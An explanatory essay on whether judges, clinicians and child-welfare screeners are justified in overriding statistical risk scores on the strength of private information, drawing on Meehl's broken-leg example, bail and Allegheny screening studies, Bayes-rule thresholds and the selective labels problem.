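# Private information as a reason to override algorithmic predictions

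## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Courts, hospitals, employers and lenders use statistical models to predict what people will do or what will happen to them, and many leave the final decision to a person who may overrule the model. A common defence of that power is that the decision-maker has information about the case that the model lacks, which economists call private information. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such information justifies departing from a formula, and economists have more recently tested the idea on real decisions, especially bail decisions.

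At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a mid-Atlantic American city, where judges are instructed to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on that risk, so they may not, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. Their task is therefore largely to predict whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released.

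To help her, the court supplies a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely the man is to miss court or commit a new offence, and a recommendation to release or detain him. The score drew on whether he was on parole or probation, his earlier arrests and convictions, and his age at first arrest, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. The judge could read all of this too. She also had the details of the current charge, demographic facts, and aggravating factors such as the man's mental health, none of which entered the score. She overrides the model if she jails a man recommended for release or releases one recommended for detention. Judges in that city did so for 12 percent of defendants recommended for release and 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

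American courts have relied on this discretion in approving the use of risk scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two such rulings on criminal sentencing, from the supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016. Both courts found the scores acceptable as long as judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them, and the Indiana court deferred to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges". *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues more narrowly that people should be able to override an algorithm when errors in the data or unusual facts about a case make it unreliable.

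### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the defence of override runs roughly as follows.

1. The decision-maker sees facts that the model lacks.
2. Some of those facts bear on the outcome that the model predicts.
3. Therefore her overrides improve decisions.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the judge learns that the man has just lost his home, which may well affect whether a court notice reaches him, and also finds him sullen. Neither is in the model's data, and at least one of them matters. But if she lets his sullenness decide the case, she makes a worse decision than if she had followed the model, despite having better information. The argument also needs the premise that she weighs what she sees well enough that overriding the model does more good than harm. People who defend override tend to leave this premise unstated, perhaps because it sounds like a formality,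 but most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

Angelova and colleagues write X for the model's inputs, which both the algorithm and the decision-maker can see, and V for private information, which only the decision-maker can see. V is private only in the sense that the model lacks it. Much of it may be in the court's own files, and these researchers could recover a good part of it. V depends on the judge as well as the defendant, since two judges may notice different things about the same man. Information does not have to be useful to count as part of V, which includes the colour of the defendant's shirt as well as his housing.

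A judge therefore draws both signal and noise from V. Signal is the part of her judgment that helps to predict the outcome, and noise is variation in judgment that does not. Noise need not be random. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, a study of judges' mental shortcuts, repeats the point that two judges who each apply a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ.

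The missing premise can take an exact form. Let Y equal 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct on release and 0 if he would not. Let p be the probability that Y equals 1 given X alone, which is what an ideal risk score would report, and let m be the probability given both X and V. Averaged over many defendants, m is at least as accurate as p, because someone who makes perfect use of extra information cannot do worse for having it. That much of the private-information argument is a theorem. But the judge does not have m. She has her own estimate, J, which she forms from X, from V and from whatever else is affecting her that day. If that remainder tells her nothing further about the defendant, then her average squared error is smaller than the score's only when

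E[(J − m)²] < E[(m − p)²],

where E stands for the average over defendants. The right-hand side measures how much the private information is worth. The left-hand side measures how far the judge strays from the best use of everything in front of her, including the facts she shares with the model. A judge can possess a great deal of valuable information and still fail this test, and where V adds little, a small amount of noise is enough to sink her. Real scores only approximate p, of course, and a badly built one gives her more room.

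The discussion so far concerns predictions, but an override is a decision. The two are easy to confuse because, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) write in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, jail-or-release decisions hinge on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. But a judge must also decide how much risk is tolerable before turning a 30 percent chance of misconduct into an order for release. Two judges who agree on the 30 percent can still issue different orders, and a judge who overrides the model because of a different tolerance for risk isn't claiming to have information the model lacks. An override alone is therefore poor evidence that the judge used private information.

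### Meehl and the broken leg

The modern form of the dispute dates from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. The title contrasts two ways of forecasting behaviour. As Grove and Meehl later defined them, the formal method uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table to get a probability, while the informal method relies on an impression that a clinician forms "in the head".

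Meehl gave defenders of clinical judgment their best example. A sociologist's equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still trust the equation. It omits broken legs because they are so rare that a sample of professors would contain too few to estimate a weight, and because the list of comparable mishaps is endless. A person doesn't need such a sample, because ordinary knowledge is enough to see at once that the prediction no longer holds.

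The broken-leg example assumes that the fact is certain, that its effect is close to certain, and that any two observers would agree about both. Meehl drew this lesson himself in a 1957 paper on when we should use our heads instead of the formula. When the two conflict, he would follow the head if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

The evidence in his book explains why that answer was so severe. According to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Most of the studies concerned success in training or schooling, relapse into crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. In a later preface, Meehl cited 136 studies, of which no more than 5 percent favoured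 the clinician's informal method.

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state the general finding as a "Golden Rule" that statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts do when both work from the same evidence. This seems not to cover a decision-maker who claims to have private information. However, several of Meehl's studies do bear on such claims, because the humans in them had more evidence than the statistical rules did.

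In Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 Minnesota freshmen, extra information gave counsellors no measurable advantage over an equation in predicting first-quarter grades. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into the equation. The counsellors had both numbers, along with an interviewer's notes, further test scores, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview of their own. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, against 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's, and the differences were not significant. Jack Sawyer reviewed the wider literature in 1966, including studies in which clinicians had interviews that the formula did not use, and also found no evidence in the clinicians' favour.

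An early parole study is closer to the bail setting, though its result is less clear. Ernest Burgess took 1,000 cases from Illinois prisons and simply counted how many of 21 recorded factors were in each man's favor or against him. When his method predicted failure on parole, it was right 69 percent of the time, while two prison psychiatrists were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. When predicting success, the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate, at 85 and 80 percent against 76 for his method. But the psychiatrists could also set cases aside as doubtful, and no one now knows how many they set aside, so the percentages refer to different groups of men.

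In these comparisons, the human and the formula made separate predictions. In an override, the decision-maker knows the formula's prediction and chooses to depart from it. Melton's study of fourteen counsellors and 543 entering students, which Meehl also reviewed, included a condition in which counsellors knew the formula's prediction. Each counsellor interviewed the student for 45 minutes to an hour before predicting his or her grades. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the three who were more accurate were not significantly so. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction still tended to do worse than the equation alone, so their departures from it seem to have reduced accuracy, though the difference was of borderline significance. Access to the actuarial table did help the weaker counsellors, who caught up with the stronger ones. The counsellors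 were graduate students, so the study is weaker evidence about experienced professionals.

### Too many broken legs

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the broken-leg case in *Science* in 1989. They granted that a clinician who spots a rare and decisive fact can beat the formula, and said this was easy to test by giving clinicians the case data and the formula's conclusion and letting them depart from it when they see fit. In the few studies that had done this, following the formula every time always worked better. In one, by Leli and Filskov, clinicians looking for brain dysfunction became more accurate once they saw a statistical rule's conclusion, but were still less accurate than the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed such results to people making too many exceptions when they are free to, so that their changes introduce more errors than they correct. They left open whether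 clinicians who overrode the formula less often might do better than it.

Overriding an equation only slightly too often can make predictions worse than the equation's own, as an invented example shows. Suppose the equation predicts that each of 100 professors will go to the cinema, and 90 go. Two of the ten who stay at home have broken legs. Someone who overrides the equation for those two alone gets 92 predictions right. Suppose she also overrides it for ten professors who look tired, but tiredness has no effect on going out. About nine of the ten go anyway, so she loses nine correct predictions, gains one, and finishes with 84, fewer than the equation's 90. Even private information that is true and relevant can be too weak to justify an override. If tiredness tripled the chance of staying in, from about 8 percent to about 24, about three in four tired professors would still go, and each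 exception for tiredness would still probably be a mistake.

People may also fail to gain from relevant facts because they combine them badly. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, gave online participants short descriptions of real offenders and asked how likely each was to offend again. Some participants read five risk factors, and others read those five and ten more, such as employment and substance use. With the longer list, a statistical model became better at ranking the offenders by risk, but the participants improved little or not at all. In one dataset, the half of the offenders whom participants with the longer list thought riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison. The model's riskiest half included 80 percent, and a random half would include 50 percent. The experiment shows that people can have relevant facts without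 predicting much better, though it did not test judges or private information, because the participants were lay people reading vignettes and the model had the same facts. The researchers also made sure that every added fact was consistent and relevant, whereas a courtroom adds lawyers' statements, victims' statements and the defendant's demeanour, some of which will be neither.

### Why economists trusted the expert

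Economists approached the same question from the opposite presumption. In their standard model, an expert chooses the best action given her aims and what she knows. A researcher who has only the court's records can explain part of her behaviour with X, leaving a residual. If she is rational and the researcher understands her aims, that residual must come from something she saw and the researcher did not. Economists had reasons for this assumption. Professionals have training, experience and something at stake, and a researcher who ignores what they may have seen will naively compare the people they jail with the people they release.

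Economists often use the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the effects of a decision. When they do, they conventionally make a related assumption, that a more lenient judge would release any defendant whom a stricter judge would release. Angelova and colleagues observe that in the bail setting this effectively requires judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct, even if they differ in leniency.

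*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests a less flattering interpretation, that the unpredictable part of judges' decisions may reflect psychological, political, economic and moral biases. It cites the jurist Jerome Frank, whose view that "uniquely individual factors" often drive judgments was caricatured as a theory about what the judge had for breakfast. Court records of decisions can't show which interpretation is right. If a judge frees a man with a long record, the record looks the same whether his employer has just vouched for him or she is merely in a good mood. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the people she treated as exceptions later behaved differently from others with similar records.

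## What kinds of information would count?

A piece of private information justifies an override only if it meets four conditions.

1. The model's inputs neither contain it nor allow anyone to infer it.
2. It helps to predict the outcome among people whose inputs are the same.
3. The decision-maker may lawfully use it.
4. She weighs it well enough that overriding the model improves the decision.

An observation can seem new to the model when it only restates the inputs, as when a judge remarks that a man has been in and out of court for years and the model already has his record. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, point out that an expert can add to a model's predictions either by having information that is not in the inputs or by applying to the inputs a rule that no model of the available kind can express. Only the first is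 private information. To look for it, they sorted 2,893 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding into groups with identical values on all nine inputs to a standard risk score. Even within these groups, doctors were more likely to admit patients who went on to suffer an adverse event. A rule that used only the nine inputs would treat everyone in a group the same, so the doctors were probably drawing on something else, such as their own examination of the patient.

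Some new information, such as the colour of a person's shirt, is worthless for prediction. Other information is useful only to someone who lacks the algorithm's inputs. A neighbour's warning that a man is always in trouble may well predict misconduct, but it adds nothing to a score that includes his arrest record if it predicts no better than that record does. In the notation used earlier, a fact counts only if m differs from p for the people it describes.

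The law can forbid decision-makers from using a fact, however well it predicts. A judge may not jail a man for his race, even if race helped to predict missed court dates in her city. But how well someone weighs a fact depends on the person as well as the fact, so the same fact can justify an override by one judge and not by another.

### How strong a fact must be

Suppose that a model puts a defendant's risk of misconduct at 20 percent, and that the judge would detain him only if the risk reached 50 percent. She then learns something new about him. The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

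odds with the fact = odds without it × P(fact | misconduct) / P(fact | no misconduct),

where both probabilities refer to defendants with the same inputs as this one. A risk of 20 percent means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a risk of 50 percent means odds of 1. The fraction at the end of the formula, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, therefore has to be at least 4. In other words, the fact must be at least four times as common among defendants who go on to commit misconduct as among those who do not.

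Among 100 defendants at 20 percent risk, 20 would commit misconduct and 80 would not. If 8 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 have just lost their homes, then half of those 16 homeless defendants would commit misconduct, which just meets the judge's threshold. If only 4 of the 20 have lost their homes, along with the same 8 of the 80, homelessness is still twice as common among those who would commit misconduct. But only 4 of the 12 homeless defendants would commit it, so the judge should release all 12.

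The ratio she needs depends on how far the score is from her threshold. If her threshold is 50 percent, she needs a ratio of 19 to detain a man whose risk is 5 percent, but only 1.5 if his risk is 40 percent. Weak facts can therefore justify an override in close cases, but overrides help least there, since moving a man's risk from 45 to 52 percent changes the order but barely improves the average result. To release a man whose risk is 80 percent, she needs a fact that is at most a quarter as common among those who would commit misconduct as among those who would not. A judge who would detain anyone above 30 percent needs a ratio of only 1.7 for a man at 20 percent. But if the model's recommendation assumes a threshold of 50 percent, much of the reason for her override is her caution rather than the fact.

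Two facts that each have a ratio of 2 multiply to 4 only if they are independent among defendants with the same inputs and the same outcome. A man who loses his job often loses his home soon afterwards, so a judge who gives full weight to both is partly counting one misfortune twice.

### Information that could qualify

Some of the best-documented examples come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used administrative records to score these reports from 1 to 20. A higher score means the county is more likely to place the child in foster care later. A screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on observations of these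 staff at work and interviews with them. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) appears to draw on the same visits, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. He had been included by mistake, and the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. This is close to a broken-leg case. The jail can confirm that he is there, his absence removes most of the danger he could pose, and staff are clearly allowed to take it into account. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department, describes a procedure that seems to make such a mistake easy. The call-screening unit adds relevant household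 members to a report and checks everyone's name against the county's data before generating a score, so if it adds the wrong person, that person's history is included too.

Callers also tell screeners things that are never entered in a database. In one case, staff decided to investigate despite a low score because of what the caller alleged about a relative who was visiting the child. In others, screeners concluded from phone conversations that a family had a high score mainly because feuding parents kept reporting each other. Repeated reports can raise the score whatever their motive. But callers can be wrong or dishonest, and parents who report each other out of spite may still be telling the truth. To weigh a suspicion of retaliation, a screener would need to know how often reports that sounded spiteful proved true, and she can't learn that from the call.

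Some information is already on file, but not in a form that the model uses. Since 2018, the Allegheny tool has included the type of allegation, because workers wanted it to reflect what callers were alleging. But it uses categories such as "Parent/Child Conflict", which show little about how serious an incident was. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker review a report that a mother was not giving her daughter prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool marked the case as low risk. The caseworker chose to override it, citing the gravity of the allegation and an earlier report of the same kind, though the tool's inputs probably reflected the earlier report in some form. Similarly, a scan in a hospital file goes unused if the risk model takes only diagnosis codes. Such information can easily meet all four conditions, but it is a weak long-term reason for overrides because developers can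 code it and add it to the model.

Impressions of demeanour are harder to defend. A defendant's sullenness is absent from the model's inputs, but he may look sullen because he is frightened or has spent the night in a cell. Two judges may also disagree about whether he looks sullen, and that unreliability weakens the impression as evidence. Suppose that real indifference to the court is present in 40 percent of defendants who would commit misconduct and 10 percent of those who would not, which gives the required ratio of 4. If a judge's impression of indifference is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, she will see it in 44 percent of the first and 26 percent of the second. The ratio falls to 1.7, and the impression raises a 20 percent risk to about 30 percent. What looks like a bad attitude may also be a refusal to admit guilt, which the law does not allow bail judges in the mid-Atlantic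 city to hold against a defendant.

A decision-maker may also know of local changes since the developers trained the model. If a court moves from the city centre to a suburb with one bus an hour, a local judge can see that people without cars will miss more hearings. Her knowledge is new, lawful and probably predictive. However, it applies to everyone without a car, and she will use it inconsistently if she remembers it only when a defendant mentions the bus, so the court would do better to correct the scores. Recent events in a single family are more suitable for an override. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues about a family that the office had just investigated and found to be providing properly for the children. An anonymous caller then made the same complaint, and the tool again gave a high score.

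Knowing what help or supervision a person will receive raises a further difficulty, because it concerns what a decision will achieve as well as how risky the person is. A score reflects the support that similar people received in the past. If a judge knows that a treatment programme has a place for a defendant, and the programme works, the defendant's risk on release may be lower than the score suggests. An interviewee in The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data* argues that housing support, treatment and case management reduce reoffending. The interviewee adds that these services make judges more comfortable about releasing people, but that comfort is not evidence of lower risk.

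A caseworker in Allegheny wanted to close a report with the maximum risk score of 20 because the child was already incarcerated and investigating the family would serve no purpose. The family's history might still have been as troubling as the score implied. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, suggest that this kind of reasoning can help on a larger scale. They ran a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of child-protection workers could consult a risk score for some of 4,681 reports. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21 percent, although the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children. One explanation they offer is that workers considered how much good an investigation would do, while the algorithm predicted only risk.

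### What only looks like private information

Many disagreements with a model concern facts that are already among its inputs. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the Allegheny research, quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to a family's situation today. The tool already used criminal history, so the worker was objecting to the weight it received. The worker could be right, because a simple model may treat an old conviction followed by a clean decade much like a recent one. Alur and colleagues distinguish this sort of limitation from missing information. But the best evidence about how much old convictions matter is the later history of many families with old convictions, and the developers are more likely than the worker to have it.

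A single judgment can mix shared and private facts. Kawakami and colleagues saw a screener discount a parent's criminal record because it had been clean for a decade and the parent had "started a new life". Of these two reasons, only the signs of a new life may have been private information.

To tell the two apart, a decision-maker has to know the model's inputs, and the Allegheny staff mostly did not. The county had deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that the tool did not use the allegation, although allegation categories had been among its inputs for more than two years. Another believed that families on welfare scored higher than comparable families with private insurance. By then, public assistance was no longer a predictor, though related records, such as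 those of public mental-health services, could still have raised these families' scores. A worker who corrects for something already included in the model makes the prediction worse, even though she believes she is improving it.

Five caseworkers said they took a family's race into account because some callers report Black families too readily. They argued that the algorithm's inputs are biased, and they may be right. Their example also shows that the condition of lawful use can be hard to apply, because non-discrimination law covers child-welfare investigations and the workers were using race to undo discrimination by others.

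Some influences on a decision have nothing to do with the case. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied sentences passed by Louisiana's juvenile courts in the working week after Saturday football games played by Louisiana State University (LSU), whose team has an enormous following in the state. Their data cover 9,234 first-time offenders whom 209 judges sentenced between 1996 and 2012. LSU lost 14 games that bookmakers had predicted it would win by at least four points, and judges passed 781 sentences in the weeks that followed. Allowing for the offence and the judge, these sentences were about 32 days longer than those passed after games that LSU was favoured to win and did win. The increase was about 6 percent of the average sentence of 514 days.

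Unexpected wins and defeats in close games had no measurable effect, and neither did surprise results for other prominent college teams or LSU's game the following weekend. Unexpected losses did not change whether a juvenile went into custody or on probation. The effect was larger for judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU, and it fell mostly on black defendants. But 14 games is a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 58 days, and the result is not statistically significant at conventional levels in the simplest version of the analysis, which leaves out the offence and the judge.

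These judges were choosing sentences rather than overriding a risk score. But an analyst who trusted them and had only the case files would have attributed the extra month to something the judges had noticed about the defendants, and the judges might well have given the same explanation.

### What practitioners say they use

The Allegheny researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Both groups said they decide whether to override the tool mainly on the details of the allegation and the social context in which the caller makes it. They often reasoned about combinations of facts. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect, and the score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. She recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the presence of young children, an earlier truancy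 report and the state of some of the children's teeth. She said one or two of these would not have been enough.

There is less evidence about pretrial judges. According to *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, an American Jail Association article promoting a new screening interview, pretrial tools often omit housing stability, substance use, mental health and employment, all of which judges often consider. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they invoked risk scores selectively, sometimes to justify punitive decisions. This makes their explanations harder to interpret. A judge who cites the score when it supports her decision, and her own knowledge when it does not, may have decided before she chose her reason.

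Interviews like these are good evidence of what people attend to, but not of whether attending to it improves their decisions. A person can sincerely describe a fact that has no predictive value, or give a useful fact far too much weight. People are also more likely to recount an override that they still think was right, and they may never learn how their other overrides turned out. A caseworker who remembers the father in jail can report one striking success, but the value of her discretion depends on all the cases in which she thought the score was missing something. The same limit applies to questionnaires, including a survey of 28 bail judges.

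The Allegheny research shows that the interviews settle little. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with corrected data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. This time the tool alone was right for 48.4 percent and the staff for 50.4 percent. They concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate, partly because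 an investigation can affect whether a child goes into care and partly because the staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

Grimon and Mills could go further because they had the notes workers wrote during their discussions and hospital records of what later happened to the children. In their notes, teams with access to the score appeared to focus more on family structure and changes in a family's circumstances, which the algorithm's inputs did not capture well. Children's outcomes also improved. However, the trial randomized access to the score, not the workers' private information, so it cannot establish how much of the improvement came from that information.

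## Why does comparing the judge with the model not settle the matter?

Comparing a judge's decisions with a model's does not reliably show whether her private information improves them. An analyst can work out which of her past defendants the model would have released and try to compare the misconduct that would result from each set of choices. But court records don't show whether the people she detained would have committed misconduct if released. She may also accept more or less risk than the model's recommendations assume, or care about something the model does not predict. Any of these problems can make her look more or less skilled than she is.

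The model's accuracy doesn't answer the question either. Developers usually report how well a model ranks people whose outcomes they know, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions. If a court released half its defendants, even an excellent model could not improve on judges who always picked the safer half, though a poor model could improve on judges who tossed a coin.

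### Missing outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label. They call labels selective when people's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In bail hearings, for example, only defendants whom the judge releases have the chance to miss court.

Suppose that a model gives 20 defendants the same score. The judge releases ten, of whom two commit misconduct, and detains the other ten. Seven of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, but nobody can know this. An analyst evaluating the detentions has to estimate the missing outcomes, usually by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. He applies the released group's rate of 20 percent and estimates that two of the ten detained defendants would have committed misconduct. He concludes that the judge was harsh because she jailed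 ten people to stop two, when she actually stopped seven. If the court took his advice and released all 20, nine would commit misconduct instead of the four he expected.

A model trained on the released defendants would make the same mistake. It would estimate the risk for all 20 defendants at 20 percent, when the true figure is 45 percent. It would also look accurate in testing, because its developers can test it only on released defendants, whose risk is 20 percent.

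Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Judges see that some young defendants have gang tattoos, know that such tattoos predict crime, and never release anyone who has one. The court's data doesn't record tattoos, so an analyst sees only that the young people judges released behaved well, and recommends releasing young people in general.

The analyst's method works if the judge's choices among the 20 are unrelated to their risk. If she had chosen by shirt colour, for example, the people she detained would have been about as risky as those she released. So by filling in the missing outcomes this way, he assumes that she has no useful private information, when he set out to discover whether she does.

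*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even without private information, when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. If judges never release anyone with a certain combination of charges and convictions, an analyst has no one to compare with the detained defendants who have it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the analyst must then extrapolate from other kinds of defendant, which requires strong assumptions about how the recorded facts relate to the outcome. It proposes learning from experts' decisions where they consistently agree. That may be sensible for an illness that every doctor recognises, but it can't help to establish whether judges know something the model does not, because judges can also agree on a mistake.

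Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the classic psychological comparisons of experts and formulas largely ignored selective labels. In a parole study, for example, researchers can count failures only among the men the board released. The objection applies less to some older studies, such as Sarbin's, in which counsellors predicted the grades of students who had already enrolled, so their predictions did not determine whose grades he could see.

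### Comparing outcomes that someone observed

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called contraction that avoids guessing what detained people would have done if released. It works because outcomes are missing only for people who were detained. If a judge released a man who then missed court, an analyst knows he could not have chosen to miss it had the judge jailed him. The analyst has to guess only when asking what a jailed person would have done if released.

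Contraction needs judges who differ in leniency but hear comparable cases. Quasi-random assignment can provide them. In New York City, for instance, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is sitting in that courthouse that day. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the method works.

1. Take the most lenient judges. They release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 commit misconduct.
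2. Take a stricter group of judges. They release 80 of every 100, and 15 of those 80 commit misconduct.
3. Rank the lenient judges' 90 released defendants by the model's score and detain, on paper, the ten with the highest scores. The records show that five of these ten committed misconduct.
4. Compare the two sets of 80. The lenient judges' remaining 80 include 13 who committed misconduct, against 15 among the stricter judges' 80.

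The release rates are now equal, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes. The stricter judges detained ten more people than the lenient judges did, which prevented three cases of misconduct. Detaining the ten people the model chose would have prevented five, and detaining ten of the 90 at random would have prevented two. The stricter judges therefore did a little better than chance and worse than the model. If they had had valuable private information and used it well, perhaps only ten of the 80 people they released would have committed misconduct, and the comparison would have favoured them. When Kleinberg and colleagues applied the method in New York, they found that detaining people in order of predicted risk would have matched the stricter judges' results with about half as many extra detentions.

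The model gets credit for the set of 80, but the lenient judges chose the first ten people to detain. If those judges are especially good at spotting danger that the records miss, some of the model's apparent success is theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at screening out hidden risks, the defendants they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the model would have underestimated the risk of the stricter judges' defendants, but its predictions were about right.

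Contraction can also only test the effect of detaining more people than the lenient judges did. It cannot show whether a court could safely release any of the ten people those judges detained, so it cannot support a claim that a model would empty the jails without raising misconduct. To support that claim, an analyst would have to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, which nobody has observed.

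Random assignment at least limits what he can say. Return to the 20 defendants with identical scores, and suppose that the most lenient judges release 16 of every 20 such people, of whom five commit misconduct. Nobody knows about the other four, but between none and four of them would have done so. Each group of 20 therefore contains between five and nine people who would commit misconduct if released. The first judge hears comparable cases and releases ten people, of whom two commit misconduct, so the ten she detains must include between three and seven who would have. The analyst's estimate of two is impossible, and the true figure of seven is at the top of the range. (These are averages. In any single group of 20, chance could produce other numbers.)

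Kleinberg and colleagues used similar reasoning to test their estimates. In their least favourable calculation, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Even then, more than half of the estimated reduction in missed court dates remained.

Later statistical work has made these comparisons more rigorous but has not removed the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier uses of differences between decision-makers as largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of a case to a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires judges to differ systematically in how they treat defendants with the same recorded facts, and the assignment to be unrelated to anything unrecorded about the defendant.

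When decision-makers see more than the records contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of counting errors. It gets a single answer by assuming that everyone has some chance of release and that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to detain is unrelated to how they would have behaved if released. The second assumption rules out useful private information.

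### Where the judge draws the line

How far apart two judges' thresholds are depends on how each weighs the two possible mistakes. Let *a* be the harm a judge attaches to detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the harm she attaches to misconduct by someone she releases. If a defendant's risk is m, detaining him does harm of (1 − m)a on average, and releasing him does harm of mb. She should detain him when the second is larger, which happens when

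m > a / (a + b).

If a judge thinks needless detention and misconduct are equally bad, her threshold for detaining a defendant is a 50 percent risk of misconduct. If she thinks needless detention is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 percent, and if she thinks misconduct is four times as bad, it is 20 percent. No amount of data about defendants can show which of these views is right.

A low misconduct rate is therefore poor evidence of skill. In the contraction example, defendants released by the stricter judges had a misconduct rate of 19 percent, against 20 percent for those released by the lenient judges. But detaining more people prevents some misconduct no matter how badly a judge chooses them, so contraction matches the release rates before comparing anything else.

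Researchers can check whether judges differ only in their thresholds. If judges rank defendants in the same order and stricter ones detain at a lower level of risk, a stricter judge should detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the next riskiest people. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the second most lenient fifth of judges took their extra detainees from all parts of the model's ranking, and only a third from the riskiest part. That alone doesn't prove the judges were mistaken, since they might have had good reasons, such as the tattoos, for thinking that some people with low scores were dangerous. But in that case their extra detentions should have prevented more misconduct than the model's choices, and they prevented less.

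A recommendation also depends on a threshold, although people often talk as if it came straight from the data. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where officials scored defendants from 0 to 24 by adding points for things such as earlier missed court dates and pending cases. In June 2011, a new state law recommended "lenient bail", release without having to post money, for scores below 14. The recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, but judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that to preserve that rate, the law would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

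Moving the threshold from 4 to 14 changes no one's predicted risk. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. A judge who kept demanding money from a man with a score of 10 would have been overriding the recommendation, but she might have agreed entirely with the score and kept using the previous month's threshold.

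### What the judge is trying to achieve

A judge may have different thresholds for different defendants. Suppose that she estimates every defendant's risk perfectly but considers a needless detention three times as harmful for a teenager as for an adult, because a teenager would miss school and spend his days among older offenders. Her threshold is 50 percent for adults and 75 percent for teenagers, so she releases a 19-year-old whose risk is 60 percent and detains a 40-year-old whose risk is 55 percent. An analyst who counts only misconduct will wrongly conclude that she misjudged which defendant was riskier. An analyst who trusts her may conclude, also wrongly, that she knew something reassuring about the 19-year-old, when she released him because of the higher threshold for teenagers.

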